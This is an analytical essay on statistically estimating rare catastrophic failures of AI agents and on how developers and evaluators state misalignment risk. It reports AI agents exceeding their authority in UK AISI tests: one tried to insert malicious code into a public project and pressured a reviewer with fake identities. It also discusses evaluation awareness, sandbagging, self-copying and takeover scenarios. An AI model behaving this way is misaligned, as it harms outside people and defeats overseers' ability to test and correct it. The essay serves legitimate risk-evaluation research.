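Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

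A thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. Ruling out agent B's rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails. Keeping the risk over a million runs to 1% requires a failure rate of one in 100 million, and confirming that rate takes 300 million clean tests. If each test takes the agent an hour, that is about 34,000 years of work.

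When the danger lies in a few bad queries, the tester also has to count queries rather than outputs. If she samples 3,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries, she has three million outputs, but if none of them is a failure, she can conclude only that bad queries make up less than about 0.3% of all queries.

### What a clean record leaves open

As we saw with expected regret, 10,000 runs of agent B have a 99% chance of showing nothing but losses of 1. The table gives the figures a tester would calculate from such a record, the true figures, and the highest figures she could not rule out:

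| Measure | From the clean runs | True figure | Highest not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 2 | about 300 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 101 | about 30,000 |
| Maximum loss | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Catastrophe probability | 0 | one in a million | 3 in 10,000 |

The last column assumes the tester knows that no run can lose more than 1,000,000. Without such a ceiling, no number of clean runs puts an upper limit on the expected loss, the CVaR or the maximum loss. The conformal guarantees for CVaR apply to losses on a bounded scale, which supplies the ceiling. The VaR estimate is correct only because the disaster is too rare to affect VaR.

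The estimates would also be far off if the disaster appeared once in the sample. The average loss over the worst 100 of the 10,000 runs would jump from 1 to about 10,001, while the true CVaR is 101. The largest loss in the sample is still a lower bound on the maximum, since further runs can only raise it.

### Forecasting from near misses

Recording only whether each test passed loses a lot of information. Two queries may both produce a refusal, although one would produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a trillion. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values in a small test to the highest values expected in a large deployment.

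Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is roughly what the worst of 1,000 queries should look like, and Q(1,000,000) the worst of a million. The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* but has no upper limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a small number of shapes that the far end of a distribution can take under fairly general conditions. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the chance that a query's score exceeds ψ is close to a straight line:

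log P(score > ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the chance on the left to 1/*n* and solving gives the score for the worst query in *n*, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting this back into a probability gives a power law:

−log Q(*n*) = *e*^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth worst has one in 100 million. Let Q be the elicitation probability of the worst query among *n*, using the tenth worst of 1,000 to estimate the worst of 100. Then −log₁₀ Q is 8 at *n* = 100 and 4 at *n* = 1,000, so it halves each time *n* grows tenfold. Extrapolating gives 2 at 10,000 queries and 1 at 100,000, where the worst query should produce a failure 10% of the time, even though the tester has probably never seen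 one. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the worst query in the test had been at one in 100,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1.1%.

The main experiments covered requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it from the model's output probabilities without sampling thousands of answers.

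Forecasts of the worst query from the tail of the scores were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The remaining forecasts must often have been wrong by a factor of thousands, though mostly about probabilities so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The tail method also erred on the safer side, underestimating the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

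It did better at forecasting how common bad queries are. The researchers counted a query as bad if its chance of producing a harmful answer exceeded a level such as 50%. From tests with too few bad queries to measure their frequency, they forecast the share in a larger set. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 or 7, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of at least 2,000. A third forecast was for the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one try. This chance can be high even if no single query is bad, because small risks add up over many queries.

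The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the method's forecast for the worst instructions was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for a forecast based on the bell curve. The researchers warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

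The extrapolation works only if the worst queries in the test belong to the same smooth tail as the ones that matter in deployment. If agent B's disaster comes from its own sampling, so that every request carries a one-in-a-million risk, a tester who can recognise the bad output can calculate that risk from B's output probabilities in a single query. If the disaster instead requires one rare combination of orders, and all other orders are harmless, the ten highest scores won't reflect it and the fitted line will underestimate the risk. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, over a range where they could check the answer. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but no one could feasibly check a forecast at that scale before deployment.

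### Finding failures and counting them

Red teams try to provoke failures rather than wait for them to occur by chance, and automated methods can search for prompts that make a bad output more likely. A failure found this way proves that the behaviour is possible and raises the lower bound on the maximum loss, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can overstate the risk by finding inputs too strange to arise in practice, or understate it by missing common ones because it searched in the wrong place or stopped too early.

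Their forecasts can help direct such a search. In one test, a red team with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

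Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate of frequency. The tester deliberately draws inputs that make failure more likely, then counts each failure for less, according to how much she over-represented the input that caused it. Suppose the combination of orders that triggers B's disaster arises once in a million runs, and the tester generates orders in such a way that it arises once in 100. Each failure then counts as 1/10,000. In 10,000 tests she should see about 100 failures, which gives

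100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = one in a million

with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary testing would need about 100 million runs to be as accurate.

For this to work, she has to know how likely each test input is in reality, which is hard for human requests, and her altered inputs have to cover every important cause of failure. If a second combination of orders causes the same disaster but her generator never produces it, the estimate will leave it out, and she won't be able to tell from the results.

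Testers can apply the same idea to an agent's own randomness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a method by Angell and colleagues that alters a model's internal activity to make it write harmful answers more often, then reweights those answers by how likely the unaltered model was to write them. This estimates the risk for a fixed query from far fewer samples. The reweighting uses the model's own probabilities, so testers don't need to know how likely an input is.

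### Estimating risk from inside the network

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures without having to find an example. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this with an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions. The goal is to estimate the chance that the detector flags the assistant's answer to a random input. Suppose this happens only when 20 features inside the network are all active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Random sampling could not reveal a probability this small, but ordinary tests can measure how often each feature is active.

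This estimate assumes that the features occur independently. If they tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The ARC researchers therefore look for ways to track a distribution through a network layer by layer, including how its variables are related. In the simplest version, they describe each layer's activations by a bell curve in many dimensions, then calculate the bell curve that best fits the next layer's output.

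They also give an example where any layer-by-layer method fails. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the function again and checks whether the answers match, which they always do. But a model of the activations that is too simple to capture the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. If a match triggered a catastrophe, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be half the true one. The errors could multiply in a network that repeats this pattern many times.

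*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a version of this problem whose answers can be checked. It estimates how often small language models, given random text from a precisely defined source, rank a particular word or symbol as most likely to come next. A sample of *n* inputs gives almost no information about probabilities much below 1/*n*, so Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method that use the network's internals. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target word or symbol. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal activations and uses it to estimate the rare probability. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

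Parulekar and Liu re-examined this benchmark in 2026 and found that the comparison depends on how one scores the estimates. The true probabilities came from running about four billion random inputs through each of the networks, which have one, two or four layers. The targets had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's loss function is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real failure.

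Wu and Hilton's best-known form of activation extrapolation, by contrast, mostly overestimates the probability of the rarest events. It splits each observed activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. From 10,000 activations it can make 100 million combinations, many more extreme than any of the originals. It overestimates because the two parts of a real activation are related, but the method recombines them freely.

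Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate a one-in-a-million chance, one could start with 1,000 activations, keep the 100 that come closest to producing the target, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and change the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold the 100 met. The method sets a new threshold each round. If one activation in ten passes each round, six rounds give an estimate of (1/10)⁶. The random changes have to follow a distribution of plausible activations, whose shape the researchers had to assume. They found that a heavy-tailed distribution worked much better than a bell curve, and traced some severe underestimates to tails that still did not match the real ones.

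Which method did better depended on the penalty for underestimating. With equal penalties for estimates ten times too high and ten times too low, the new method usually did better. Wu and Hilton's loss function gives a penalty of 1.4 for the high estimate and 6.7 for the low one. The older method did better under that function because it tends to overestimate. A principal checking for catastrophes would probably accept the false alarms, but one choosing between two agents would not want an error that is larger for the agent with rarer failures, because it could hide the difference between them.

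By then, ARC had moved to simpler networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton described the conjecture behind this work, that for anything random sampling can estimate, some method that exploits the network's structure can do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) confirmed one case of it, for a basic type of neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The method uses the weights to calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. It tracks averages, variances and correlations, as well as higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

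The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method can match the accuracy of sampling while reducing computation by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did still better on rare events. With about as much computation as running *N* samples, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than one in *N*.

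Developers might also use the method in training. A dangerous event that occurs once in a billion inputs may never appear in a model's training samples, in which case the model learns nothing about avoiding it. Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers could train the model to reduce the estimated risk directly. ARC has shown this only for a simple task, copying one random network's behaviour into another, and it did no better than ordinary training.

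These networks had random weights, which no useful agent has. Training creates relationships between activations that the method doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no general way yet to find the important ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including a model with 432 parameters. So this programme has produced good evidence that one can beat the sampling limit in principle, but no usable estimate for a deployed system.

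### Ten runs out of 122

For frontier agents, the evidence comes mostly from counting failures in tests. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

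Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and had the same failure rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 4% to 15%. But 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the average describes none of the models well:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
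| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The first two intervals overlap, but the difference between nine runs and one is unlikely to be pure chance. Forty-four clean runs are too few to show that any of the five other models is safe.

Even these intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. If, for example, runs came in groups of about ten that succeeded or failed together, the 122 runs would provide only about as much information as 12 independent runs, and one failure in 12 gives an interval from 0.2% to 38%.

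The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. That may have pushed it towards more extreme methods, though agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed. These conditions probably make 8.2% higher than the rate for a typical user. But a deployed agent also meets users who deliberately try to misuse it and situations AISI did not test, so the figure isn't an upper bound on the deployment rate.

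The count is also subject to a selection effect, because AISI examined these 122 runs in response to an alarm during one of them. A fair estimate for AISI's cyber testing as a whole would have to include evaluations that raised no alarm, along with any unsanctioned actions in them that nobody noticed. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for such actions.

The runs show that the behaviour is possible and, in this setting, common enough to find. A sample of 122 runs has a 71% chance of containing at least one example of something that happens in 1% of runs, but only about a one in 8,000 chance of containing something as rare as B's disaster. None of the 19 actions was a catastrophe in the sense of a loss above a threshold, so the count can be used to estimate how often agents exceed their authority, but the probability of catastrophe can't be derived from it.

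### When the tests differ from deployment

When the mix of situations differs between tests and deployment, the upper bound from the rule of three loosens by a calculable amount. Suppose an agent can fail only in one kind of situation, which is 100 times as common in deployment as in the tests. Three million tests without a failure would then support an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate in deployment, instead of one in a million. If the situation never arises in the tests, they give no upper bound. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or a small trial release. This makes the tests more like deployment, but the mix can still change as users find new purposes for the model and attackers adapt to it.

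An agent that can tell when people are testing it creates the same problem, except that the agent itself separates the tests from its other runs. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent behaves catastrophically in 1% of runs that it takes to be real, and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99.99% of tests, its failure rate in testing is one in a million. A tester would need three million clean tests to rule out that rate, and would still be misled if they applied the same bound to deployment. The correct bound is 3/*n* divided by the share of tests that the agent fails to recognise. Testers don't know this share, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reveal it. They can increase it by making tests harder to distinguish from real work.

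The effect could make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. An agent may do things it otherwise wouldn't if it thinks no real people are involved, or hold back if it suspects somebody is watching. Without knowing which happened, we can't tell whether the 8.2% is too high or too low.

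An agent can also escape detection without recognising tests. ARC notes in a footnote to its programme statement that an AI usually spends much longer in deployment than in training, so it could act badly at a low constant rate. If the chance of bad behaviour were one in 10 million per run, 100,000 tests would have a 1% chance of catching it, and 100 million runs in deployment would contain about 10 failures.

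ARC thinks even rough tail estimates might be enough to distinguish an honest agent from one that is only pretending to be safe. The pretending agent will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it has some chance of acting catastrophically even on test inputs. An honest agent's chance should be far smaller, because catastrophic actions are usually too complicated to perform by accident. Being able to use rough estimates matters because exact ones are probably out of reach. Calculating such probabilities for arbitrary programs is at least as hard as some problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

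The argument requires a detector with some chance of recognising each catastrophic action. If a more capable agent knows of a catastrophic action that the detector will always miss, it can take that action without affecting the estimate. The detector's false alarms must also be rarer than the pretender's mistakes, or the false alarms will hide the difference between the agents.

The input distribution must also include inputs that would cause the agent to make mistakes. An agent might wait for a particular event that it expects in the real world but that its testers could not invent. Every test input would then be harmless, and the estimated risk would be close to zero, which is correct for the test distribution. ARC's researchers hope to address this by including in the estimate whatever the agent knows about the inputs it will meet, but they do not yet have a method for doing so.

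## How developers and evaluators state misalignment risk

AI companies have to decide whether to use and release their models long before anyone can estimate rare failures well, and some now publish their reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

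### An average over catastrophes

Anthropic rates the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by falsifying the results of AI safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely. The rating is based on the expected total catastrophic harm from the models' misaligned behaviour, counting only harm that nobody prevents.

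This is an average, but it differs from expected regret because it leaves out ordinary losses. With a catastrophe threshold *c*, it is

expected catastrophic harm = P(L ≥ *c*) × average loss when L ≥ *c*

With *c* at 100,000, this measure is zero for agents A and C and 1 per run for agent B, which is half of B's expected loss of 2. It therefore ranks the three agents in the same order as the catastrophe probability does, but it would double if B's disaster were twice as large. Like any expected total, it grows the more an agent is used.

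Much of the harm is indirect. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting a safety study, and the corrupted study makes a later disaster one percentage point more likely, the model adds one in 100,000 to the chance of disaster. The rating therefore covers more than the chance that the model causes a disaster by itself.

Anthropic divides the total by where the misalignment comes from. Someone might engineer it deliberately, or it might arise naturally in training. Natural misalignment may be known already, or it may be unknown and severe. If it is unknown, it may be pervasive, showing up across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, showing up only on particular ones. For each kind, the harm is roughly the chance that it exists, times the damage it would do, times the chance that nobody stops the damage. The main claims supply different parts of this calculation:

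| Anthropic's claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | An expected loss |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The probability that training has produced a bad model |
| Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | An expected loss |
| Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | The probability of averting a catastrophe, given misalignment |
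| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The same, for a worse kind of misalignment |
| Threat modelling is sufficient | Whether the list of possible disasters is complete |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Either a probability or an expected loss |

None of these claims is about maximum loss or CVaR, and readers can't calculate either from them. The claims about pervasive misalignment come closest to a catastrophe probability, but only when combined.

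In its claim about known misalignment, Anthropic concedes that the models misbehave, but argues that the examples are concerning, not catastrophic, and that the models seem to be trying too hard to complete their tasks. On this account, known misalignment is frequent and mild, like agent A's losses. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action on the internet.

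Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to judge how likely pervasive misalignment is: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the training processes it used, and its alignment tests of the finished models. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, but "very unlikely" based on all four together.

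That can be sound reasoning. Suppose we start with even odds, and each line of evidence alone would cut the probability to 20%, or odds of one to four. If the four are independent, the odds multiply to one to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four would miss the same problem, the probability could stay near 20%.

They do share an assumption, Anthropic's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model that could plan and act in secret might go through training, testing and use without leaving signs of bad intentions. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the assumption holds, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then about 0.26%, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the assumption is wrong. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities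 than it believes.

### Harm that can be undone and harm that can't

Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from the models it uses internally. For reversible threats, it argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause catastrophic harm, and that people would probably notice at least one of them and fix the problem.

The more harmful acts a model needs to carry out, the less likely it is to finish unnoticed. If people have a 50% chance of noticing each act, independently of the others, a model that needs one act has a 50% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a model that needs five has about a 3% chance. The irreversible threats that Anthropic considers most likely are a model copying itself to outside computers and a model running undetected inside the company. Anthropic argues that people would probably stop these too before they led to catastrophe,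 but it can't rely on repairing the damage afterwards.

Both kinds of catastrophe are described as "likely to be mitigated". A 90% chance of preventing each would fit that description, but a failure could do far more harm in one case than in the other. If failing to stop a reversible threat causes 1,000 units of harm and failing to stop an irreversible one causes 1,000,000, a 10% chance of failure adds 100 units to the expected loss in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

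A third category is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly puts too little effort into safety research across many tasks. The low effort does little damage on any single task, so a threshold applied to each run would miss it. Anthropic concedes that diffuse sandbagging is hard to detect, but argues that people might still catch it and that it is unlikely to be catastrophic by itself.

### What "low" leaves undefined

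A word such as "low" does not specify the size of the risk, the period, or the number of runs it covers. Combining several such words makes the estimate even vaguer. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 60%. If pervasive misalignment always led to catastrophe unless mitigated, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.4%. Another reader might take the same words to mean 0.1% and 70%, which gives 0.03%, about 13 times less. Neither reader could calculate an expected loss, because the argument about pervasive misalignment includes no rating of how much harm the misalignment would do.

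Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic examined nine pathways by which a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It judged that each pathway contributed little expected risk and concluded that the total was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepted this inference. But nine risks each just below some limit could add up to almost nine times that limit.

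METR's wording shows how little separates "low" from "very low". The summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorses the view that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "low", while the body agrees that the risk from internal use is "very low". Less than a year later, the main change in Anthropic's rating was from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic acknowledged in August that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low".

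The change could mean that the risk has grown tenfold, or that it has risen slightly and crossed a boundary between ratings. The threat's name has also changed since Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which called it "sabotage", so anyone comparing the two ratings also has to check that they cover the same events.

### METR's reviews

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi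 sums up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

Reviewers who see only a written argument can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion, but they can't check whether the company omitted contrary evidence. In 2025, METR had not only the unredacted pilot report but also Anthropic's internal review, sample data from alignment tests, written answers to its questions and interviews with staff.

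*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4, puts sabotage risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk and doesn't argue that the risk meets a level fixed in advance. Even an accurate report of this kind may not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

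METR agreed with that conclusion and accepted one of the three general claims behind it, that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It only "mostly" agreed with the other two, that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations. METR's main objection was that a model might act on a kind of misaligned instinct without writing the motive down, which would make harmless-looking written reasoning weaker evidence that the model had no such motive. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities.

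The reviewers wanted Anthropic to explain which evidence mattered most, so readers could tell which findings would overturn the conclusion. The review process improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version raised 3 and 9, some of them new.

The models' unreliability is no longer a main claim in the August 2026 argument. The first claim is about what the models can do covertly, which is close to what METR had doubts about in 2025. METR (2026) had a related disagreement about an earlier sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It concerned the alignment assessment's sensitivity, which is the chance that the assessment would find severe misalignment if it were there.

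Suppose the chance of severe misalignment is 1% before an assessment that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1% if the assessment's sensitivity is 90%, but only to about 0.5% if its sensitivity is 50%. Two reviewers who disagree about the sensitivity could therefore both call severe misalignment "very unlikely" while their estimates differ by a factor of about five.

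A reviewer can also find that an argument fails to support its rating without claiming that the true risk is higher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for another danger, automated AI research. Such a finding is a reason to widen the range of possible risks, but is not evidence for any particular higher figure.

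### A better-behaved model that carries more risk

A model can behave better on average than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, is an example. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* discusses the document that reports the model's test results. The final version attempted destructive actions in only 0.3% of cases in a study of real use, and it behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6 in a study of coding work.

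AISTR offers an explanation for why average-case measures and risk assessments can move in opposite directions. A more powerful model can act more independently, and people rely on it more, so its remaining failures can do much more damage. An average over test cases usually doesn't capture this, because it measures how often the model misbehaves without weighting each case by the harm it would do in real use.

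For example, suppose an older model does something destructive in 1% of tasks and each failure causes a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 1 per task. Its successor fails in only 0.3% of tasks, but people trust it with more important systems. If 1% of its failures cause a loss of 100,000 and the rest still cause a loss of 100, its expected loss is about 3.3 per task. The newer model is riskier even though it fails less often, and expected loss shows this without a tail measure.

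If only one failure in a thousand causes a loss of 100,000, the newer model's expected loss falls to about 0.6, so it now has the lower expected regret. Its catastrophe probability is still three in a million per task, while the older model's is zero. The published failure rate would be 0.3% in both versions of the example, so choosing between the models would require knowing how severe the failures are.

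If people gave the newer model ten times as many tasks as the older one, it would cause three times as many failures, despite its lower failure rate.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Mythos Preview, assesses capabilities as well as behaviour, with separate sections on the model's ability to reason in ways people cannot read, to keep secrets, and to act carefully and decisively. Greater ability in these areas increases the damage a model with harmful goals could do and makes a clean test record less reassuring, though it doesn't give a model such goals.

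### Limits with numbers in them

A principal who has an estimate of the risk must still decide how much is acceptable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set that limit. A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack. A risk threshold limits the chance of harm directly. For example, it might require that an AI system not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

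They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because nobody could estimate the risks reliably. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Britain's regulator sets targets for how often accidents may occur, based on the radiation dose that someone outside the site could receive. The tolerated frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in dose, from once a year for the mildest category to once in 10,000 years for the worst. Engineers can compare such limits with a design's curve, of the kind Kaplan and Garrick recommended. The design is acceptable if its curve stays below the limit at every level of harm.

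The faster the limit falls as losses grow, the stricter it is on large accidents. Suppose the chance of losing at least *x* may not exceed 10/*x*. Agents A, B and C all pass. If the limit is instead 10,000/*x*², A and C still pass, but B fails because its chance of losing 1,000,000 is 100 times the permitted one in 100 million. The second limit falls faster than the loss grows, so one huge loss counts as worse than many small ones with the same expected total.

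Some recent AI rules define how large a catastrophe must be but do not set a tolerable probability. California's 2025 law SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These numbers work like the catastrophe threshold *c*. To be covered, the risk must be foreseeable and material, but the law does not specify an acceptable probability.

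Anthropic's numerical threshold for automated AI research is a limit on capability, set at double the rate of progress that developers achieved without AI assistance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements can both be right, because a warning threshold is supposed to trigger before the danger becomes large.

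Applying a numerical threshold also requires evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, concluded that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can check how the threshold is defined more easily than whether the company has crossed it.

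Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the discussion of outside auditing has come too early, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. A rule such as "no more than a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year" would make clear how much risk is tolerated, but two auditors could still disagree about whether a model complied.

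### Estimates for the whole world

Public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe measure something else. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will take more care, but thinks the risk is still exceptionally high under realistic policies.

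This is the probability of a catastrophe for the world under a particular course of action, so it covers many companies, models that don't exist yet, and governments' responses. Anthropic's "low" concerns certain models at a certain date, so it is compatible with the coin-flip estimate for the world. A hundred successive models, each with an independent 0.7% chance of causing a catastrophe, would together have about a 50% chance of causing at least one. The risk could also be almost zero for present models and very high for a few later ones. The estimate for the world therefore doesn't show whether agent A or agent B is safer.

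Such estimates are controversial. Mother Jones reports that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be years rather than months away. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects that such numbers look precise and empirical but depend on assumptions that few people examine. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Its writers claim no special expertise in AI but have long studied predictions of environmental disaster. In their experience, supposedly new dangers usually resemble old ones, and people can reduce them by more ordinary means than either side suggests. They ask for a careful account of how a catastrophe would happen.

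In his lectures, Christiano describes how AI systems might use hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. He argues that the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control. Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence in the same incident that the agents acted of their own volition, though it agrees that software can do terrible damage without volition.

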